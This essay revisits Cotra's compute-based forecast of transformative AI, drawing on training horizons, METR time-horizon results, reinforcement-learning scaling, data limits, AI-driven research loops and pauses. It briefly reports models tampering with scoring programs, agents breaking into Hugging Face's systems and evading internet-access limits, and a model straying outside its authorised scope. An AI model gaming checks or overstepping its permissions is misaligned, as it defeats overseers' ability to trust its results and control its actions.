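Some valuable tasks are also naturally short. A venture capitalist can study a company and decide within days whether to invest. It may take years to learn whether the decision was right, but a model learning this task doesn't have to run during those years, so the wait requires little computation.

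Cotra expected developers to need years to build the tools and know-how for these methods, so she found horizons of a few minutes more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020. She acknowledged that a more accurate forecast would make short horizons more likely over time. Because her forecast did not do this, it is somewhat too pessimistic about 2036.

### Averaging short and long horizons

A transformative model would probably learn different skills over different lengths of time, and even a small share of long-horizon training can account for most of the compute. If 1% of the signals take a year each, the average horizon is at least three and a half days, and it rises to more than a month if 10% do.

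Cotra also describes a model in which the number of signals falls steadily as their horizons get longer. Its ten classes of skill have horizons of 1 second, 10 seconds, 100 seconds and so on up to a billion seconds, or 32 years. A share q of the signals goes to the shortest class. The same share of what is left goes to the next class, and so on, until the longest class gets the rest. A high q means short skills transfer well, so each longer class needs only a few examples of its own.

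With q = 0.8, 80% of the signals take one second, 16% take ten seconds and 3.2% take a hundred. The longest class gets the remaining 0.2^9, or about one signal in two million. The average horizon, weighted by these shares, is 921 seconds, or about 15 minutes. With q = 0.2, 13% of the signals are in the longest class and the average is 4.4 years.

Cotra gives those two results. The other rows below use the same calculation, and the last column applies her formula to a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters.

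| q | Share of signals in the 32-year class | Average horizon | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years | 9 × 10^38 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days | 1 × 10^37 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 51,000 | 7 hours | 2 × 10^35 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes | 6 × 10^33 |
| 0.9 | 1 in a billion | 9 seconds | 6 × 10^31 |

Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of a hundred, and nobody can estimate q that precisely. At q = 0.8, only one signal in two million takes 32 years, but these signals account for more than half of the computation. The total therefore depends almost entirely on how many very long examples a model needs, which in 2020 was a matter of intuition. Cotra leaned towards long horizons when she started her report and was very uncertain by the end.

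### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known evidence on long tasks comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the task time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task, and the model is usually several times faster.

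METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. On a logarithmic time scale, the curve has the form

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),**

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. This doesn't mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

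Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these results:

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

METR's 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After METR added longer tasks in early 2026, the LessWrong post *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimated recent growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every three to four months.

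The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and so left little evidence for an upper limit. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results, treating those times in different ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but METR hasn't published the data needed to check.

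The same multiple of task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. The tenfold increase in time horizon from GPT-4 to o1 was therefore probably a smaller achievement than the next tenfold increase.

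A model may also cheat on a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores it. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people then review those runs and decide whether to change the score. Counting such a run as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly. There are few very long tasks, so a handful of these decisions could noticeably change a leading model's estimated time horizon.

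METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

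### Two quantities called a horizon

The task time horizon is the length of task a finished model can do, while Cotra's effective horizon length is how much experience it takes to produce one learning signal during training. A model could learn entirely from feedback on single words and still complete a task that takes a person a day, which would be evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

In Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, Scott Alexander conflates the length of tasks a model can do with the training horizon needed to produce that model. He concludes that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out because METR's results have moved past seconds and through the range of hours. But the anchor assumes that training with signals a few seconds or minutes apart is enough to produce a transformative model, not that such a model can only do tasks that take seconds. The ability to do long tasks would count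 against the anchor only if developers had needed long training horizons to achieve it.

A rough calculation suggests that they didn't. GPT-5 took about 10^26 FLOP to train, a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. A language model performs about six FLOP per parameter in each subjective second, if a second is three tokens. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, but Cotra's formula gives the longest average horizon that this budget could have paid for:

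- With 100 billion parameters, the model needs about 10^12 signals, and the average horizon is at most two and a half minutes.
- With a trillion parameters, it needs about 7 × 10^12 signals, and the average is at most two and a half seconds.

Yet GPT-5 can do many software tasks that take a person two or three hours. If OpenAI needed fewer signals than the formula requires, the average horizon could have been longer, but then training with long horizons would also take less compute than Cotra thought. Either way, this is evidence of a lower compute requirement for this kind of work.

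Evidence from software tasks is weaker evidence about other kinds of work, because a long software task may consist of many short ones. A programmer can run the code after each change, see what broke and try again. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists some differences between METR's tasks and ordinary work, which METR acknowledges. In METR's tasks, a program can score every solution, no other people or agents are involved, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. A model can do well on such tasks without having to choose between plans whose results will only become clear months later.

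Failure on a long task is just as hard to interpret. The model may lack an ability that only training on long tasks can produce, or it may be too small, in which case a larger model trained on the same short tasks might succeed. METR's tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

Alexander makes a better argument about how long the training horizon must be. Most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do, and he suspects that the average employee of an AI laboratory stays for less than a year. If a succession of employees who each stay that briefly can do valuable research, a model may never need to learn from attempts lasting several years. This is a reason to doubt the upper part of the long-horizon band, but a model might still need to learn from attempts lasting weeks or months.

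### How reasoning models learn from longer attempts

Since 2024, developers have added a large stage of reinforcement learning to the training of language models. They give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics question or writing a program that passes a set of tests. The model makes several attempts, each with a long chain of reasoning, and the training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely.

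Training on chains of reasoning already involves fairly long horizons. A chain of 10,000 tokens takes about 55 subjective minutes at three tokens per second, and a pass-or-fail check gives only one training signal, at the end. That falls in Cotra's medium-horizon band. However, the model has already learned language, facts and much of its reasoning from predicting text, so it may need relatively few of these longer signals.

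Suppose that a model learns from 10^13 signals of one second each, and its developer then uses the same amount of computation again on hour-long attempts. That is enough for nearly three billion attempts. The average horizon is still only two seconds, although half of the computation has gone into hour-long training.

Developers rarely publish how they divide computation between the two stages. *metr time horizons now 10x year* attributes part of the recent acceleration to reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending. While that share is small, a developer can spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning without making the whole run much more expensive. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total budget.

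The returns also diminish. Khatri, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, carried out what they call the first large-scale systematic study of this kind of training, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips (GPUs). They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve, which *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since updated, writes as

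**R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (M / C)^B).**

Here R is the average reward after training with computation C, R0 is the reward at the start and A is the ceiling. M is the computation at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B describes how steeply the curve rises. Suppose a model starts by solving 20% of its problems, the ceiling is 80% and B is 1. It solves 50% when C equals M and about 75% with ten times as much computation, but another tenfold increase raises this only to just over 79%.

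Developers can raise the ceiling, most effectively by using a larger model. The larger of the two models in the study matched the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Letting a model reason for longer also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress.

The curves predicted the results of longer runs well, and the longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. If the GPUs were about as fast as H100s, that run used roughly 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1/3,500 of the computation used to train Grok 4. The training problems also had checkable answers. The study is therefore evidence that reinforcement learning is predictable for such problems, but it doesn't show how many training signals a model would need to learn to do a project lasting months.

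The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that reinforcement learning becomes less efficient as attempts get longer. A pass-or-fail result contains at most one bit of information, so if an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, the model learns at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. A subjective year is about 100 million tokens, so a year-long attempt provides 10,000 times less information per FLOP than a 10,000-token one. The result contains even less information if the model nearly always fails, averaging only 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1%. Text prediction, by contrast, provides a correct answer after every token.

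The same reasoning makes H a multiplier in Cotra's formula, so it shouldn't count as a second reason to expect high costs. The bits also differ in value. Much of the information in a web page concerns things like which of two synonyms the writer chose, while a bit about whether a proof works is directly useful. Developers can also score the parts of an attempt separately, which recovers some of the lost information if somebody can tell early on which parts are good. That is easy for a program with tests and much harder for a new research direction. MIT Technology Review similarly says in its report on METR's update that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm.

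### Learning a new skill on the job

Cotra's argument for long horizons was about learning efficiently, so the most relevant evidence would be a direct comparison of how quickly people and models learn an unfamiliar job. METR's time horizons come close in one respect, because neither the models nor the professionals know the task beforehand. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, so to finish, a model has to learn how the system works and use that knowledge. When Cotra wrote her report, she had the impression that GPT-3 could learn from examples in its input only when the task would take a person less than a minute.

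But this kind of learning lasts for hours, and the test ends before experience on the job would start to matter. METR compares its professionals to new hires or freelancers, whereas someone who has worked on a project for a year knows its history, its users and many things that nobody has written down. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

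Figures from inside AI companies are consistent with this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% time horizon on OpenAI's own research is therefore probably around two to four hours, while Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours on METR's tasks in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's results and concludes that the forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing.

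Progress on real work has still been quick. In October, OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Difficulty also depends on the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own products, and a low success rate could reflect missing context or unclear instructions as much as poor learning.

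If a model can't learn a new field over several months as a researcher would, developers may also be able to work around this by collecting examples from that field and training the next version on them. This would be enough for work that changes slowly, but much less useful in a field where AI was producing new ideas faster than people could turn them into training data, which is the situation Cotra had in mind.

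### How many long examples a model needs

These results narrow the dispute to how many year-long examples a model needs. Suppose a developer has 10^31 effective FLOP, the short-horizon median, to train a model of the size Cotra assumed, and uses half of it for year-long attempts. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, that half is enough for about 16 million attempts. If 16 million examples can teach the model whatever can only be learned over a year, a run of short-horizon size is enough. For the long-horizon anchor, Cotra assumes 6.5 × 10^14 signals that take about a year on average, or about 40 million times as much experience as the 16 million attempts.

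The genome anchor gives an estimate between the short-horizon and long-horizon ones. Cotra suggests skills that take years to show results may not involve much learning, because our genome holds so little information. Under her formula, a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes would need about 20 billion signals. If each signal took a year, training would take 7 × 10^33 FLOP, which is closest to the medium-horizon median.

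The evidence from software and mathematics fits the short-horizon class fairly well. Models that learned with an average horizon of seconds or minutes now do work that takes a skilled person hours, and their training has remained affordable even with longer attempts added. Models have had no comparable success at choosing research directions, judging open-ended work or mastering a new field over months. The medium-horizon class is a reasonable guess for those abilities, but a weak one, because nobody has published a large training run that tests it.

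The long-horizon anchor looks less likely than it did in 2020, because it requires an average horizon of at least 12 days and developers have achieved a great deal with averages far below that. It might be fair to raise Cotra's weight on the short-horizon anchor from 20% to between 30 and 35%, taking most of the difference from the long-horizon anchor. A much higher weight would assume that research judgement will improve in the same way as coding, but METR's staff have yet to receive a useful test from a model.

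## Data, experiments and AI that does AI research

Cotra's calculation treats computation as the only constraint on a developer. Karnofsky thought there were probably others, because a developer also has to run experiments and find a way to give a model a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter. But he expected useful AI to attract money and talent, which could speed up that other work.

### The supply of text

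The largest training run of 2036 will probably use 10^30 to 10^31 FLOP. If a developer used all of that to train a model to predict text, following the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it would need about 2 to 6 quadrillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable public text written by people totals roughly 300 trillion tokens, so the developer would need 6 to 19 times that amount.

Those 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, a size the largest runs will reach in about 2028 if they keep growing 3.6-fold a year. Using every token four times would allow a run of 4 × 10^29 FLOP, assuming that repeated tokens are as useful for training as new ones.

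This is less of a problem for the short-horizon anchor than it seems. If algorithms have become 700 times more efficient since 2020, a single pass through the public text amounts to about 2 × 10^31 effective FLOP, twice the anchor's median. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) also cites research suggesting that most algorithmic progress is "data-augmenting", meaning that models learn more from the same amount of text.

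However, part of that 700-fold gain came from choosing better text. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web pages gives only a one-time boost. Developers can train on images, video and text generated by other models, but little of this material records how somebody carried out a long project.

### Tasks and graders

To train a model on research projects, a developer has to build a setting in which the model can do the project and have a person or system judge the result. Cunningham and colleagues found very few estimates of what developers spend on data of any kind, so any figure for the cost depends on assumptions.

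Half the compute of a training run at the short-horizon median is enough for about 16 million year-long attempts by a model of the size Cotra assumed. Suppose experts grade the attempts for $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed for skilled work on AI training in a study that The Decoder describes. Spending an hour on each attempt would cost $2.4 billion and take 8,000 years of full-time work, while spending a week on each would cost $96 billion and take 320,000 years. A large AI company could pay $2.4 billion, but an hour isn't long to judge a year of research. Grading for a week per attempt would cost about as much as the largest training run anyone might plausibly pay for by 2036.

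The developer would also need a million different year-long projects for the AI to attempt, along with the data and software for them, even if the AI attempted each project 16 times.

Developers can reduce the cost by having a model do most of the grading. AI systems could also design the environments, and Cunningham and colleagues think this might make it easier to get more data for the later stages of training than to get more good web text. The evidence so far is discouraging. Designing an environment to train an AI system is much like designing a test for one, and METR's staff found none of the tests that AI models designed for them useful.

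Customers are another source of data. Karnofsky expected companies to learn from how people work with AI as it spread through the economy. A firm that uses an agent for months produces the kind of long record that the web lacks, and it in effect grades the work by keeping or discarding it. But some results take years to arrive, such as how patients respond to a drug that a model designed, and better grading can't shorten that wait.

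### The cost and pace of experiments

In 2024, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computation for final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. The total was therefore about ten times the computation of the final runs, which matches the top of Cotra's range of two to ten times the cost of the final run for a whole project. At that ratio, a $25 billion run in 2036 would come with $225 billion of other research computing.

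The ratio could fall, because developers don't have to enlarge every experiment when they enlarge the final run. But Gundlach and colleagues found that some inventions save much more computation at large scale than at small scale, and small experiments may miss these.

Experiments also take time, which limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose AI can do a share p of the work s times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

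**1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).**

If AI does 70% of the work ten times faster, the project speeds up only 2.7-fold. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't speed it up more than 3.3-fold. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic believes it has already encountered it. As Claude models wrote more of its code, human code review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

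Researchers can respond by thinking more and testing less, for instance by choosing experiments more carefully or stopping hopeless ones early. Nobody knows how much testing this can replace. Cunningham and colleagues describe an inconclusive attempt to estimate it from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computation. They suggest that AI companies could ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

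The total computing power of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so developers should be able to run far more experiments of any given size by 2036.

### Whether current methods can get there at all

Some critics think that today's methods can't produce human-level intelligence at any scale. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, makes this case against language models. He argues that text contains too little information about how the world works, and that an intelligent system needs a model of the world with which it can predict the consequences of its actions and plan. He has also argued that the errors of a system that writes one token after another accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

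**(1 − e)^n.**

If such an error occurs once per 10,000 tokens on average, a 10,000-token answer is right 37% of the time, and a 100,000-token answer is almost never right.

The formula assumes that a model can't notice and correct its own mistakes. Reasoning models often can, which helps explain how they solve problems using very long chains of reasoning. Self-correction doesn't answer LeCun's point about world models. But he objects to predicting text as the way to human-level AI, not to training large neural networks, so the system he has in mind might still need an enormous training run.

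Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues more generally that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training data and poorly on others, and that reliable reasoning requires combining them with explicit symbols and rules.

Karnofsky replied to this kind of criticism in his summary of Cotra's report. He doubted that pattern recognition and true understanding were deeply different, since people's reasoning also tends to break down in unfamiliar situations. He also thought the critics had not defined true reasoning precisely enough to predict which tasks would be difficult for AI, and pointed to Marcus's critique of GPT-3 as an example. Progress since GPT-3 has strengthened this reply.

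His third reply was that even if AI needs breakthroughs, well-funded researchers with plenty of computation might find them over several decades. That is reasonable for 2060 but much less convincing for 2036. The Transformer appeared in 2017, and nine years later the systems based on it have yet to transform the economy. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the critics are right and, if they are, a one-in-four chance that a new approach arrives and matures by 2036. Any estimate for 2036 made without considering their objection should then fall by a quarter.

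### How AI research could speed itself up

Besides the investment boom that Karnofsky had in mind, a more direct feedback loop has become important, in which AI systems do some of the research that improves them. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, describe its strength as the product of three numbers:

**r = a × b × c**

where

- a is the percentage improvement in algorithms that results, in the long run, from 1% more research effort
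- b is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability
- c is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times more efficient.

The points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. If r is above 1, progress accelerates even if nobody adds people or chips, but if r is below 1, it slows unless those inputs keep growing.

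Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set a to 1. They estimate c at 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if each point of capability raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare two Claude models 16 points apart. When the first came out in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives r = 0.56.

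With r = 0.56, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 5.6%, then 3.1%, and so on, for a total of about 23%. If each point added 20% to research effort instead, r would be 1.3. The same 10% improvement would then lead to further improvements of 13%, 17%, 22% and so on, each larger than the last.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls a similar quantity a "reproduction number", by analogy with the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. It adds that a system can cross the threshold before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be fast even below it. The second point follows from the formula. If people and chips keep growing at a steady rate, algorithmic progress settles at 1 / (1 − r) times the speed it would have without the loop. At r = 0.56, that is 2.3 times as fast.

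The estimate of r is very sensitive to the survey. Cunningham and colleagues think engineers probably overestimated their gain. If the gain was really twofold, r falls to 0.28. But if the full fourfold gain came over the last eight points, each point added 17% and the loop is already above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

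The calculation also leaves out the loop Karnofsky described, in which revenue pays for more chips and data. In the fuller model, the strengths of the research and money loops are added together, so with r = 0.56 the money loops would have to contribute another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. Nobody has measured how strong the money loops are. They are slower than the research loop, because building a data centre takes longer than changing a training program, and they weaken once spending can grow no faster than the economy.

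Two other limits could stop an acceleration partway. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a level set by the available computation. Automated research would then stall until developers built larger clusters. AI could also become much better at tasks that can be scored quickly and clearly, such as optimising code, without improving as much at the work that drives economic growth. The loop could then run fast for years without producing transformative AI.

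### How strong the loop is so far

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures, but it measures itself. Its R&D Automation Index uses an Epoch AI scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or closely collaborated on more than 90%, and none of the work was fully autonomous.

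According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude examined how the company carries out these tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels, so a Claude model was rating Claude's contribution. The index also measures how independently AI works rather than how much faster the work gets done. Even if the 26% took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast.

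Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that this implies more than twice the research output, assuming the code is as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. Supervision takes up much of the extra capacity. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents in a study Anthropic published in October spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

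OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows that the company's median researcher went from spending almost nothing on coding agents in February to about $600 a day in late August, or roughly $150,000 per working year. OpenAI evidently finds the agents useful, but this spending doesn't show how much research they produce.

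The best evidence on overall pace comes from a METR investigation of Anthropic from August to October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributes around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant, and little of it to faster growth in computation. Anthropic's own September figures showed no sustained doubling of its pace, which is consistent with 1.9 but not with the upper part of METR's range.

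METR had access to unpublished results and interviewed staff, so this is stronger evidence than a company's own announcement. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and readers have to trust METR's judgement. The tests also favour tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that they were working up to twelve times faster, which is a good reason not to use staff surveys to estimate how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had already criticised Anthropic for relying on such surveys.

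A loop well below the self-sustaining threshold could produce a pace of 1.9. A much faster pace would probably require AI to take over more of the judgement in research. Anthropic's own comparisons suggest some progress on this. In April, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whole projects instead. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, credit for renting GPUs and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions.

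The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions similar to the researchers' own, then dismissed them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of the $3,000. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in much the same ways.

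The agents had other AI systems review their drafts. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts found later, and never recommended acceptance. If AI can already recognise weak research, developers could use it to score training attempts, although a model might learn to satisfy such a grader without doing better research.

Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew they were reading AI-written work, and developers have released stronger models since. But a METR test with a clear score points in a similar direction. Volunteers had made the training of a small language model 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each further 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. Six AI models that started from an already optimised version made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI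 R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit.

A loop this modest could still matter a lot for 2036. If algorithmic progress on a transformative task has been only half as fast as on benchmarks, affordable computation doesn't reach the medium-horizon anchor by 2036. If AI doubled that slower rate from 2026, affordable computation would reach the anchor in about 2033.

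### Slowing down on purpose

Developers and governments could also delay transformative AI deliberately. In 2026, developers began to pause training for safety reasons. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI stopped some training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That pause lasted two weeks. In late September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and operation involving tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

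Two weeks is a small delay. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a developer that stops completely for two weeks ends up with about 9% less than if it had continued. Other developers don't have to stop, and Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company would only change who leads. It called for a system that would let companies in several countries slow down together and verify that the others were doing the same.

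In September, Amodei asked for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a statement by about 1,337 AI company employees who want the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Later that month, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, but none of these steps requires anyone to train more slowly.

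Local opposition has had more direct effects. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that it ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that the cancellations of the past three years total $85 billion. That is about $28 billion a year, or 4% of what the largest cloud companies plan to spend in 2026.

A binding agreement could achieve much more. The table shows how the probabilities for 2036 would change if all progress in chips, algorithms and spending stopped for one or two years and then continued as before. Each probability is replaced by the same forecast's probability for 2035 or 2034, estimated from a straight line between published values.

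| Forecast | No delay | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon anchor, measured trends | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Medium-horizon anchor, measured trends | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
| Short-horizon anchor, Cotra's 2020 inputs | 2035 | 2036 | 2037 |
| Chance that the computation is affordable by 2036, Cotra's 2020 model | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036, Cotra in 2022 | 35% | 32% | 28% |

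A one- or two-year delay therefore lowers the probability by a tenth to a fifth. The delay matters most to someone who expects transformative AI just before the deadline. If computation reaches the medium-horizon anchor in 2030 and the economic effects take another four years, a two-year delay moves those effects from 2034 to 2036, and any further setback would push them past the deadline.

Real agreements would probably not stop everything. If governments banned only the largest training runs for a year, factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep improving algorithms, so the first run after the ban could be almost as large as it would have been without the ban. Developers would still lose what they would have learned from the skipped runs. A lasting slowdown could delay transformative AI more than a short pause. Halving the growth rate of effective compute, in orders of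 magnitude per year, from 2027 to 2031 would have the same result as stopping growth completely for two years.

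## What evidence would support each side

### Repeating Cotra's test with today's training runs

In 2020, Cotra marked down the lowest training requirements because runs of that size had not produced a transformative model. Developers have since completed much larger runs, so the same test now rules out more. If a big enough run would already have had visible effects, then

**new weight ∝ old weight × share of the anchor's distribution not yet ruled out.**

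Dividing each product by the sum of all the products makes the weights add up to 100% again.

Take 10^29 effective FLOP as the cut-off, a level Grok 4's training run passed in 2025 if algorithms have improved threefold a year. About two thirds of the lifetime anchor's distribution lies below it, and about a sixth of the short-horizon anchor's. The lifetime anchor keeps a third of its 5% weight, or 1.7 points. The short-horizon anchor keeps five sixths of its 20%, or 16.7 points. The other hypotheses lose almost nothing and keep 75 points between them, which brings the total to 93.3. The new weights are

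- 1.7 / 93.3 ≈ 2% for the lifetime anchor
- 16.7 / 93.3 ≈ 18% for the short-horizon anchor.

The largest runs of 2026 have probably reached about 10^30 effective FLOP. Using that figure as a cut-off would rule out roughly four fifths of the lifetime anchor's distribution and a third of the short-horizon anchor's. These shares are rough because they come from approximating each distribution as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

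| Hypothesis | Weight in 2020 | Cut-off at 10^28 | Cut-off at 10^29 | Cut-off at 10^30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 19% | 18% | 15% |
| Genome | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 31% | 32% | 34% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 16% | 16% | 17% |
| Evolution | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| More than all of these | 10% | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Even the strictest cut-off lowers the short-horizon anchor by only five points, and it makes success in the near future slightly more likely. About a third of that anchor's distribution lies between 10^30 and 10^32, and the update raises that portion from 6.7 to 7.5 points of the total. On recent trends, effective compute would cross that range in about two years.

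The cut-off might be too high because algorithms may have improved less than benchmarks suggest. At the rates Cotra assumed for the two aggressive anchors, the largest run of 2026 had only about 10^28 effective FLOP, and the weights hardly change. But slower progress also means that affordable computation reaches the other anchors later. A forecast that uses threefold progress to put the medium-horizon crossing in 2030 must also use it when counting the runs that have already fallen short.

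People also need time to put a model to use. If a transformative system's effects take two and a half years to appear, only training runs up to mid-2024 count, and the cut-off is again about 10^28.

Cotra also took AI's modest earnings and market value in 2020 as evidence against the lowest compute requirements. Investors now put far more money into data centres, so the market is weaker evidence against requirements just above today's runs. But developers have also tried much more of the compute they can afford. Cotra compared a record training run of about $1 million with what $30 billion could buy, a 30,000-fold gap. The largest runs now probably cost around $1 billion, which leaves a 30-fold gap.

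### What would show that smaller runs are enough

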